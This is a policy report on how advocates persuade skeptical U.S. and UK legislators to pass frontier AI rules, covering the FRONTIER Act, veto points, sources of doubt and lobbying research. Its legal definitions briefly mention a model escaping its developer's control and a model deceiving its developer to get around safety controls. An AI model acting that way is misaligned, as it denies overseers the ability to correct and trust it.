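# Persuading Skeptical Legislators to Adopt Frontier AI Regulation

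## Frontier AI rules and the legislators who decide on them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train. Frontier AI regulation places binding duties on those developers, such as publishing safety plans, reporting dangerous incidents, admitting outside auditors or halting a system when the government orders it.

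Such duties need a majority in a legislature, and often more. Many of the legislators who vote on them are skeptical. Some are undecided, and others oppose the rules outright. Scientists, advocacy groups, companies and constituents try to win them over with meetings, written evidence, amendments and outside pressure. The skeptics are sometimes right. A rule can miss the danger it targets or cost more than the harm it prevents, and an honest expert has to allow that a skeptic may have noticed this first.

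American drafters define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a phrase like "most capable" is too vague for a statute. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. New York's law uses it, and so does the leading federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced in July 2026. The bill counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run. It also sorts developers by how much money they take in and how much they spend on AI development, and gives each higher tier more duties. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

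The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help, beyond what is publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring software and job losses fall outside this definition, so a legislator who worries mainly about those may find a frontier bill irrelevant.

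### The main instruments

Transparency rules require developers to publish how they test and control their models. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), every frontier developer in New York must issue a basic report when it deploys a new model, and large developers must also keep a public safety framework and review it each year.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, such events include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

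Outside auditors can check whether a developer followed its own plan, which is called a compliance audit, or they can assess more broadly whether the plan is good enough. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act includes both: large developers face a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones must also retain an independent verification organization that judges whether their safeguards are adequate.

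Licensing means requiring government permission to do something, such as train or release a model. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to get a license, but the verification organizations must get one from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Liability lets people who are harmed sue the company responsible. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents.

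The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical means to switch off their systems.

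A ban forbids a class of system altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to outlaw "superintelligence" and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

These measures differ so much in cost and scope that a legislator can reasonably support incident reports but reject a ban, or accept audits but distrust an official who can halt a company's work.

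### How a bill becomes law, and who can stop it

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but it then has to get through a series of stages where someone can stop it, usually by doing nothing. Political scientists call these stages veto points.

The committee chair is the first legislator who can stop a bill. The Speaker of the House refers each new bill to the committees whose subjects it touches. LegiScan's record *US HB9925* (2026) shows that, on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, it was referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, for the parts within that committee's field, to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule without arguing against it, and most bills fail this way. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, a majority of the whole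 House.

If the chair is willing, the committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and members question them. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses. The committee then holds a markup, where members propose and vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A majority of the committee can defeat the bill at this stage or rewrite it until its sponsor no longer wants it.

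In the House, the majority party's leaders decide whether a bill reaches the floor. The Rules Committee, which they control, sets the length of debate and decides which amendments members may offer. A simple majority can then pass the bill. In the Senate, the majority leader controls the calendar, but most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. A single senator can cause further delay by withholding the unanimous consent that the Senate relies on to save time. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

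A bill also lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and its supporters sign on again.

Some measures avoid much of this path by being attached to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Opponents of regulation tried the same approach in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

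State legislatures work much the same way, with a governor in the president's place. People with no formal role in the process can also apply pressure. Utah's HB 286, a frontier bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. A White House office then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

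### What the staff do

Legislators seldom read long bills without help from their personal staff. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, divided between Washington and the home district, so the legislative assistant who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too. This assistant takes most of the meetings, writes the memo that the member reads, and often recommends whether to support a bill.

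Committee staff work for the chair or the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, and specialize more than members' personal staff. They plan hearings, suggest witnesses, negotiate text before a markup and know which objections other offices have raised. An advocate who convinces a member but never speaks to the committee staff may find that the agreed wording is later changed or dropped.

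Each chamber has its own office of legislative counsel, nonpartisan lawyers who turn a member's idea into legal text. They give no opinion on whether a policy is wise, but they ask what a term covers, which existing law the bill changes and who would enforce it. Small errors matter at this stage. For example, in the FRONTIER Act text of 22 July 2026, the definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)", although the definitions are numbered and the intended one is number 12.

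Many state legislators work part-time and have few or no staff, so an outside expert's written account may be the only technical analysis they see.

### Where ministers control the bills

In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the House's time. Ministers decide which bills the government introduces, and government lawyers draft them. Bills with the government's backing usually pass, but other bills rarely do, even when many legislators like them.

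Backbenchers, the members of Parliament who hold no ministerial or opposition front-bench post, can introduce their own bills. But the Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for these bills, and a few opponents can block one by talking until its time runs out. Backbenchers mainly press ministers, by asking questions, proposing amendments, running committee inquiries and threatening to vote against their party. The House of Lords can amend most bills and delay them, usually for about a year. The monarch's assent is a formality, so there is no equivalent of the president's veto.

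Persuasion in London is therefore aimed mainly at ministers, and winning over a backbencher is mostly a way to reach one. In Washington, a member of Congress who is convinced can sponsor a bill and bargain for votes.

### The position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have moved ahead without one, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

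New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company determines, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must alert a competent authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae, in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), adds that the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

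The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, including to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

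The main federal document is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026. It relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external audits. Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus in Congress on what a binding law should contain. Members also disagree about preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. In November, Trahan proposed a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

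The elections of 3 November 2026 changed who decides on frontier AI rules. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026) and will hold 56 seats in the new Senate. The Senate total includes two independents who sit with them (Outlook India, *A Third Impeachment?*, 2026). Democrats will chair the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

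Democrats cannot legislate alone. Even if all 56 of their senators vote together, they need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, as The Rio Times points out in *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later said he might cooperate on healthcare. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. Trump also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in a September post, quoted by WLRN in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

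Not all Republicans share his view. Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas did the same with the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members, according to Lau and colleagues. A Democratic majority does not end disagreement among Democrats either. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

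### Terms from the research

Some of the strongest evidence on persuading legislators comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign legislators or their offices to different treatments, such as a briefing or no briefing, and compare what the groups then do. Random assignment matters because advocates often visit offices that already agree with them. If those offices later back the bill more often than others, they might have done so without the visits.

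A null result means that a study did not find an effect distinguishable from zero, not that the effect is zero. In a hypothetical study, researchers brief 217 House members, and 26 of them later support a bill, compared with 22 of the 218 members who were not briefed. The difference is about two percentage points, but with groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly -4 to 8 points. The study therefore could not rule out that briefings raise support by six points, an effect that would be well worth an advocate's time.

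Cosponsorship is a legislator's formal, public support for a bill that someone else introduced. Researchers often use it to measure persuasion because Congress records each name with a date and members sign as individuals. Votes are a poorer source because party leaders choose which ones take place, and most bills never get one. The FRONTIER Act has had no floor vote, but its cosponsors can be tracked from the start. Obernolte began with five, two Republicans and three Democrats, and Crowell & Moring counted eleven by 18 November.

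A signature is easy to give, however, and does not bind the member to vote for the bill. It may also come from someone who would have supported the bill anyway. A skeptic who agrees only to let a markup go ahead gives the sponsor valuable help but does not appear on the list of signers.

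## Finding out why a legislator doubts

Two legislators can refuse to cosponsor the same bill for unrelated reasons. One may never have heard of training compute, while the other understands it well and thinks federal auditors would do more harm than the models they audit. A clear explanation of the technology may win over the first, but the second already knows what it would cover.

Legislators doubt frontier AI rules for at least seven reasons: limited knowledge of AI, disbelief in the hazard, principled opposition to regulation, concern about rivalry with China, views on state and federal power, distrust of the messenger, and electoral or donor interests. Many skeptics have more than one reason, and the one they give in public may not be the one that decides their vote.

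### Seven sources of doubt

Legislators often doubt because they know little about AI, and information resolves this kind of doubt better than any other. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the UK parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. She briefed more than 70 of them between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced systems. Her estimate is an impression of members who agreed to meet her, so it may not hold for Parliament as a whole. Still, only 23 percent of MPs in a 2023 YouGov survey felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023*.

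American officials have reported similar gaps. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Some 52 percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent adequately informed. Use of AI has spread since then. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. But using a chatbot does not teach anyone how its developer tests it for dangerous abilities. Knowledge does not guarantee support either, since a legislator may learn how compute thresholds work and conclude that they miss the danger.

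Well-informed people can still doubt that the hazard is real. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and she also encountered the assumption that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developer. Test results and records of real incidents can change such views, and are more likely to do so than general warnings. But evidence for one hazard does not establish another. For example, a model breaking into a company's servers is little evidence that models can help someone build a biological weapon. An advocate ought to have evidence on the specific hazard in the bill when a skeptic asks for it.

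Other legislators accept the danger but still oppose the rules, because they expect regulators to be slow, ill-informed or too close to the biggest companies. More evidence of danger does not address that objection. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed over what government should do. Evidence about a particular rule, such as what it has cost companies to comply with California's SB 53, is more likely to persuade these legislators.

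Even positions on regulation can change. Among the Republican officials in that survey, support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, while among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 percent. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, but the researchers could not separate its effect from that of other events that year. Because they asked county and town officials about AI in general, the shift is weak evidence about how members of Congress would view audits of frontier developers.

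Concern about China depends partly on factual questions: how far American companies lead, how much a rule would slow them, and whether China would accept similar limits. Legislators disagree about the answers. At a conference in September 2026, Republican Brett Guthrie of Kentucky rejected the idea that China would hold back if the United States limited its own frontier AI. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Greg Casar told the same conference that a pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Evidence on how much Chinese developers depend on American models would be relevant to both positions, but it would not persuade someone who wants the United States to lead whatever the consequences. The concern is also a stronger argument against a pause than against incident reports, which need not slow training.

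People who agree about AI can still disagree about state and federal power. Republican Kat Cammack of Florida said that companies could not survive 50 different state frameworks. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research and advocacy group, instead credits Texas, Florida and Utah with holding companies to account while Congress did little, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. A bill's sponsor can settle this kind of doubt through the wording of a preemption clause, but not with evidence about what models can do.

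Two small surveys found disagreement over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators, in which 73 percent of Democrats wanted federal regulation. Among Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 40 percent preferred state regulation, 24 percent were undecided and 8 percent wanted no regulation. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8 percent would be two people. Congressional aides were less divided. In a survey publicized in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 percent wanted a mix of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* adds that the parties' aides differed by less than a point, but gives no sample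 size.

Some legislators doubt the person who brings the evidence. Parliamentarians have suggested to García Martínez that AI executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, which she calls a fair concern. A large company may also favor rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. More data from the same person seldom eases these doubts, but it might help to have the data presented by someone who doesn't stand to gain.

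Information about AI is least likely to persuade a legislator who is worried about the next election or about donors. Anthropic and OpenAI both broke their own records for lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, with Anthropic spending $1.6 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. However, spending and donations are weak evidence of a member's motives, because companies often support people who already agree with them. Voters' opinions are more likely to change such a legislator's position. The Associated Press reported that 64 percent of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But that question combined AI with data centers, so a legislator cannot tell whether voters cared about frontier models or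 about a data center near their homes.

### How AI became a party issue

Early AI bills often drew votes from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) examines why, and what later divided the parties. In December 2021 the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also used testimony, debates and votes to trace four AI measures that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

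Legislators in both parties agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about how to address it. Ninety-six percent supported careful management of AI, and 65 percent preferred to start regulating at once rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Another 53 percent of Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8 percent would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building the government's own AI expertise.

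Jacobson and colleagues explain the division through four "partisan triggers": how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. Legislators have room to compromise on a new issue because the parties have no settled position on it. But when a bill touches something the parties already dispute, such as racial discrimination or the size of government, members tend to take their party's existing position.

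In Idaho, the 2019 bill concerned software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. A colleague denied that there was any racial bias to fix, and the bill narrowly left committee. Chaney then dropped that requirement but kept one that opened the software's documents to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release defendants without bail, helped draft it. Business interests can therefore push Republicans toward regulation as well as away from it.

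Illinois moved in the other direction. In 2019, legislators from both parties voted to require employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. In 2021, the legislature added a requirement that some employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.

The contrast was sharper in Colorado. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, the state passed a stricter bill restricting facial recognition in policing and schools, and Republicans split. Six academics supported that bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one, which suggests that they had objected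 to something other than regulating AI.

The evidence is thin for such a broad explanation. Only about 2 percent of the legislators replied to the survey, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The four bills differed in subject, tools and witnesses, so the study cannot show which trigger mattered most. It also covered only bills that passed. The data predate ChatGPT, and none of the bills dealt with frontier models.

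Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the early agreement was superficial. Republicans may have accepted a notice requirement because it implied approval of AI in hiring, and Democrats because they saw it as a first step toward stronger rules. They suggest that keeping the problem vague may help get regulation started. But an advocate who relies on vagueness leaves legislators unsure what they have agreed to, and may lose their support once the bill names specific duties.

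### Diagnosing a particular legislator

An advocate can work out much of why a legislator is skeptical before asking for a meeting. The voting record is the natural place to start, but some votes reveal little about individuals. For example, senators with very different views of federal regulation joined in the near-unanimous Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. Cosponsorships and votes on comparable subjects, such as chip exports, drug approval and nuclear safety, can reveal more.

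The questions a legislator asks at hearings can help identify what they doubt. A member who asks how a company measures dangerous abilities may lack knowledge or doubt the hazard. One who asks what an audit would cost a start-up is already thinking about the rule. However, staff often write these questions, so they may reflect an assistant's doubts instead of the member's. The date and audience of public statements also matter, because a member may say different things to a business group and a parents' group. García Martínez recommends searching Hansard, the official record of UK parliamentary debates, before a meeting.

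A planned data center, a chip factory or a university laboratory in the district suggests whom the legislator hears from, but it does not show what the legislator concluded.

Some beliefs come out only in conversation. One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, told García Martínez that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. More evidence about models would not have addressed this doubt, which was about corporate boards. García Martínez advises advocates to ask what lies behind a vague "that won't happen" rather than accept it. Her example is to ask whether boards always prevent harm, but that is a leading question. Asking "What do you expect would happen inside the company?" gives the legislator more room to explain and to tell the advocate something new.

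It also helps to ask whether a legislator would still object if her stated reason no longer applied. If she cites China, advocates can ask whether she would support the same duty if Chinese developers had to meet it too. If not, China is probably not her main reason. Advocates can also ask what evidence would change her mind, and should be ready to answer the same question about their own view.

A legislator may refuse to sign on to a bill because she expects it to fail, even if she has no doubts about its rules and would happily vote for it. In April 2026, only 11 percent of senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought that a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress.

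### Classifying four Republicans

Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker of the House, gave several reasons for caution on 13 September 2026. He said AI needed "guardrails" but the United States must not lose its edge over China. He also said that AI companies disagreed on what the guardrails should be, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to understand the technology. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution", according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Two weeks later, he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026).

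Johnson grants that a hazard exists, so his doubts seem to come from concern about China and a preference for self-regulation. He also says that Congress as a whole lacks knowledge of the subject. In November he backed adding chip export limits to the defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Those limits bind American companies, so he accepts some compulsory rules, at least where they are meant to keep China behind. A useful test would be a bill that required only incident reports and had the main developers' endorsement. If he opposed it, neither concern about China nor disagreement among the companies would explain his position well, and principle or electoral interest would become a more likely explanation.

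Senator Ted Cruz of Texas does not dismiss the danger either. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reported an interview in which he said that killer robots were coming and that he would rather they were American than Chinese. He put the American lead at about six months and argued that China would take over if the government shut down the industry. Bolt (2026), in *Ted Cruz*, had earlier reported his call for the country to lead in AI through free markets and free speech. His statements are consistent with both concern about China and principled opposition to regulation.

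But Cruz was arguing against a shutdown, so it is unclear from his remarks what he thinks of a duty that would take developers a few days' work. If he accepted such a duty, that would support the China reading. If he rejected it even after seeing good evidence that it would not shorten the American lead, he would be objecting mainly on principle.

Josh Hawley of Missouri has backed oversight of advanced AI as well as protections for children. In 2025, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program. An advocate who knew only his GUARD Act might conclude that he accepts regulation but cares about children's safety rather than frontier risks. That bill would restrict AI companions for children and create criminal liability for makers of sexually explicit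 chatbots, according to Cochrane's description in WYSO's report. Hawley may still object to a particular frontier bill, but a basic briefing on why such models need oversight would probably waste the meeting.

Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, still supported "comprehensive" AI regulation after the Senate rejected the moratorium, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Yet by December 2026 he had not signed on to Trahan's rewrite. The most likely reason is that it would narrow preemption. But Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte may object to those duties instead. Trahan could find out by offering him a version with the new duties and the original preemption clause,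 since his signing it would show that preemption was the obstacle.

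## Choosing whom to approach and who should speak

In Washington, a committee chair is usually the most useful member to approach first, because cosponsors seldom force a chair to schedule a bill. Rank-and-file members matter more once the bill needs votes, or when a chair wants proof that members of both parties would support it. In London, a minister may respond when dozens of backbenchers raise the same question, so ControlAI's many meetings with parliamentarians made sense there. The same number of meetings with junior members of the US House might not advance a bill.

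Because of the 2026 elections, advocates who spent two years getting to know Republican committee chairs and their staff will have to start again with the Democrats who replace them. Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, so winning over an undecided Republican there would help more than adding another Democratic cosponsor.

### Helping allies or changing minds

Political scientists disagree about what lobbying does. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that it mostly helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. In their model, which borrows from the economics of consumer choice, a legislator wants progress on several issues but has limited staff hours to divide among them. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text or a count of likely votes doesn't change her preferences, but helps her make more progress on the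 issue they share with the same effort.

Suppose an aide can spare ten hours a week for AI, and an amendment takes forty hours to prepare. If an expert does thirty hours of that work, the amendment is ready in one week instead of four. A firm opponent has no use for this help because she does not want the amendment. Hall and Deardorff offered their theory to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who need no convincing.

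The rival theory is that lobbyists change legislators' positions by giving them information they lacked. In Zelizer's (2018) simple version, from *Legislating while Learning*, a legislator's utility from a bill is −(x̄ − x)² − Var, where x is her preferred policy, x̄ is the policy she expects the bill to produce, and Var is the variance, which measures her uncertainty about what it will produce. She supports the bill if her utility is above some threshold. A briefing can correct her expectation or reduce her uncertainty.

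For example, policies might lie on a line from 0 (no rules) to 1 (the strictest rules), and the utility threshold for signing might be −0.05. A legislator whose ideal is 0.4 expects a bill at 0.5 but thinks it could fall anywhere on the line, which gives a variance of about 0.083. Her utility is −0.01 − 0.083, or −0.093, so she declines to sign. If a briefing convinces her that the bill is at 0.5, the variance disappears, her utility rises to −0.01 and she signs. An opponent whose ideal is 0.1 starts at −0.243 and rises only to −0.16 after the same briefing, so she still declines. If the bill is stricter than the first legislator expected, the briefing may give her a better reason to refuse.

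Zelizer's first experiment, in which he briefed state legislators on veterans' bills, fits this pattern. He measured each legislator's similarity to a bill's sponsor by how often the legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At the average level of similarity, 10.7 percent of briefed legislators cosponsored the bill, compared with 5.1 percent of those not briefed. Briefings made little difference among legislators who had seldom cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Zelizer treats this comparison cautiously because he could not randomize similarity. It also does not show which of the two theories is right, because a briefing both informs a like-minded legislator and saves her work. Zelizer called his briefings a "subsidy" in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

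Accounts from AI advocates tend to support the subsidy theory. In May and June 2023, an advocate using the name Orpheus, who worked with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Orpheus and hath report in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that about 10 percent of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and could advance a bill. Orpheus thought that most of the trip's value probably came from finding such people. Many staffers asked for draft legislation, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe. But Orpheus had no comparison group and admitted that staffers are polite even to visitors who waste their time.

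However, a campaign that only helps its allies will not win over the Republican senators it needs. Allies can do the drafting and recruiting, while undecided members are the better audience for a briefing. Trying to convert firm opponents is seldom worth the effort, but one meeting may still be useful because an opponent may point out a real flaw in the bill or agree not to block a narrower one.

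### How support spreads between legislators

Cue-taking means deciding how to vote by following a better-informed or trusted colleague. Briefing one legislator could therefore influence the votes of others too. This effect is hard to measure because friends in a legislature often vote alike simply because they already think alike.

Zelizer avoided this problem in a second experiment, in 2016, in a southern state where most legislators share office suites. He randomly assigned briefings on 16 veterans' bills among 81 legislators, but never briefed two officemates on the same bill. If the officemates of briefed legislators signed a bill more often than other unbriefed legislators did, information from the briefing had probably spread. Legislators in this state largely choose their own suites, so officemates tend to be friends from the same party.

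When Zelizer pooled this experiment with the first, he found that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 10.4 percent, and that having a briefed officemate raised it by 3.5 points. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) put the indirect effect at 80 percent of the direct one. He gave a lower figure of about 60 percent in the Niskanen Center interview, with one new cosponsor for every 20 briefings and one more through an officemate for every 33.

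The pooled figure combines very different results. The effect on officemates was zero in the first experiment and 6.4 points in the second, which is larger than the direct effect of 4.4 points. The table shows how many extra cosponsors to expect from twenty briefings on one bill if each briefed legislator has one unbriefed officemate.

| Estimate used | Briefed legislators | Their officemates | Total |
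|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer's 2022 figures | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Both experiments pooled | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| First experiment alone | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Second experiment alone | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pooled, bills that failed in committee | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Pooled, bills that reached the floor | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

On the usual estimates, spillover therefore adds roughly half a cosponsor for every twenty briefings, but it may add nothing. The last two rows matter most for frontier AI bills. Legislators seem to have looked to their officemates mainly when a vote was coming, and the FRONTIER Act has not reached the floor. The timing is consistent with this. Zelizer gave his briefings between weeks five and eight of a session of about fourteen weeks. Support among briefed legislators began to rise around week eight or nine, but support among their officemates rose only in week ten or later,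 so an advocate who counts signatures two weeks after a briefing would miss this effect.

Zelizer's evidence for briefing both members of an office pair is too fragile to plan a campaign around. When both officemates received a briefing on the same bill, each was 11.8 percentage points more likely to sign. Twenty briefings would then produce 2.4 cosponsors if they went to ten pairs, compared with 1.6 if they went to one member in each of twenty pairs. But the 11.8-point estimate comes from just 88 combinations of a legislator and a bill, all in the first experiment, and the advantage appears only after Zelizer adjusts for differences among bills and legislators. The raw cosponsorship rate was 19.7 percent when both officemates were briefed, slightly below the 20.8 percent for legislators briefed without their officemate.

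Spillover would probably be smaller on a contested issue. Few legislators object to helping veterans, so a colleague's signature may be all the reassurance they need. Zelizer expects members to know more already about a prominent, divisive bill, hear from more voters about it and face more pressure from their party. He also expects smaller effects in Congress, where members have more staff to study bills. Frontier AI falls somewhere in between because the issue is prominent, but most members are still unfamiliar with the details of audits and compute thresholds.

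In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong studied 289 mid-Congress committee appointments between 1979 and 2015, usually made after another member had died, resigned or moved. He assumed that the new committee member would learn about the committee's subjects while everything else stayed much the same. He paired each new member with colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills (at least ten over the previous three Congresses if they belonged to the same party, or five if they did not). For each pair, he compared votes on the committee's bills in the Congress before the appointment and the Congress after, then compared that change with the change in a similar pair with neither member on the committee.

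Agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points from an average of 73.5 percent, or 3.9 more votes in agreement over a two-year Congress. Members have many such colleagues, and Fong estimates that cue-taking decides about 18 percent of all votes (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 32 percent).

The effect was 4.5 points between members of opposite parties and 1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, between members of the same party. Same-party colleagues already voted together 84 percent of the time, so an expert's example had little room to increase agreement. Members of opposite parties voted together 55 percent of the time.

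Fong's study was not randomized, and it examined expertise gained through months of committee work, which an outsider's briefing may not match. His results still suggest that an advocate who wants a particular Republican's vote could look up which members of Energy and Commerce or Science wrote the bills that Republican has cosponsored, and brief those members first. Office location alone is a poor guide. Zelizer cites an earlier study by Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair, who used the random assignment of office space in Congress and found no consequential influence between neighbors.

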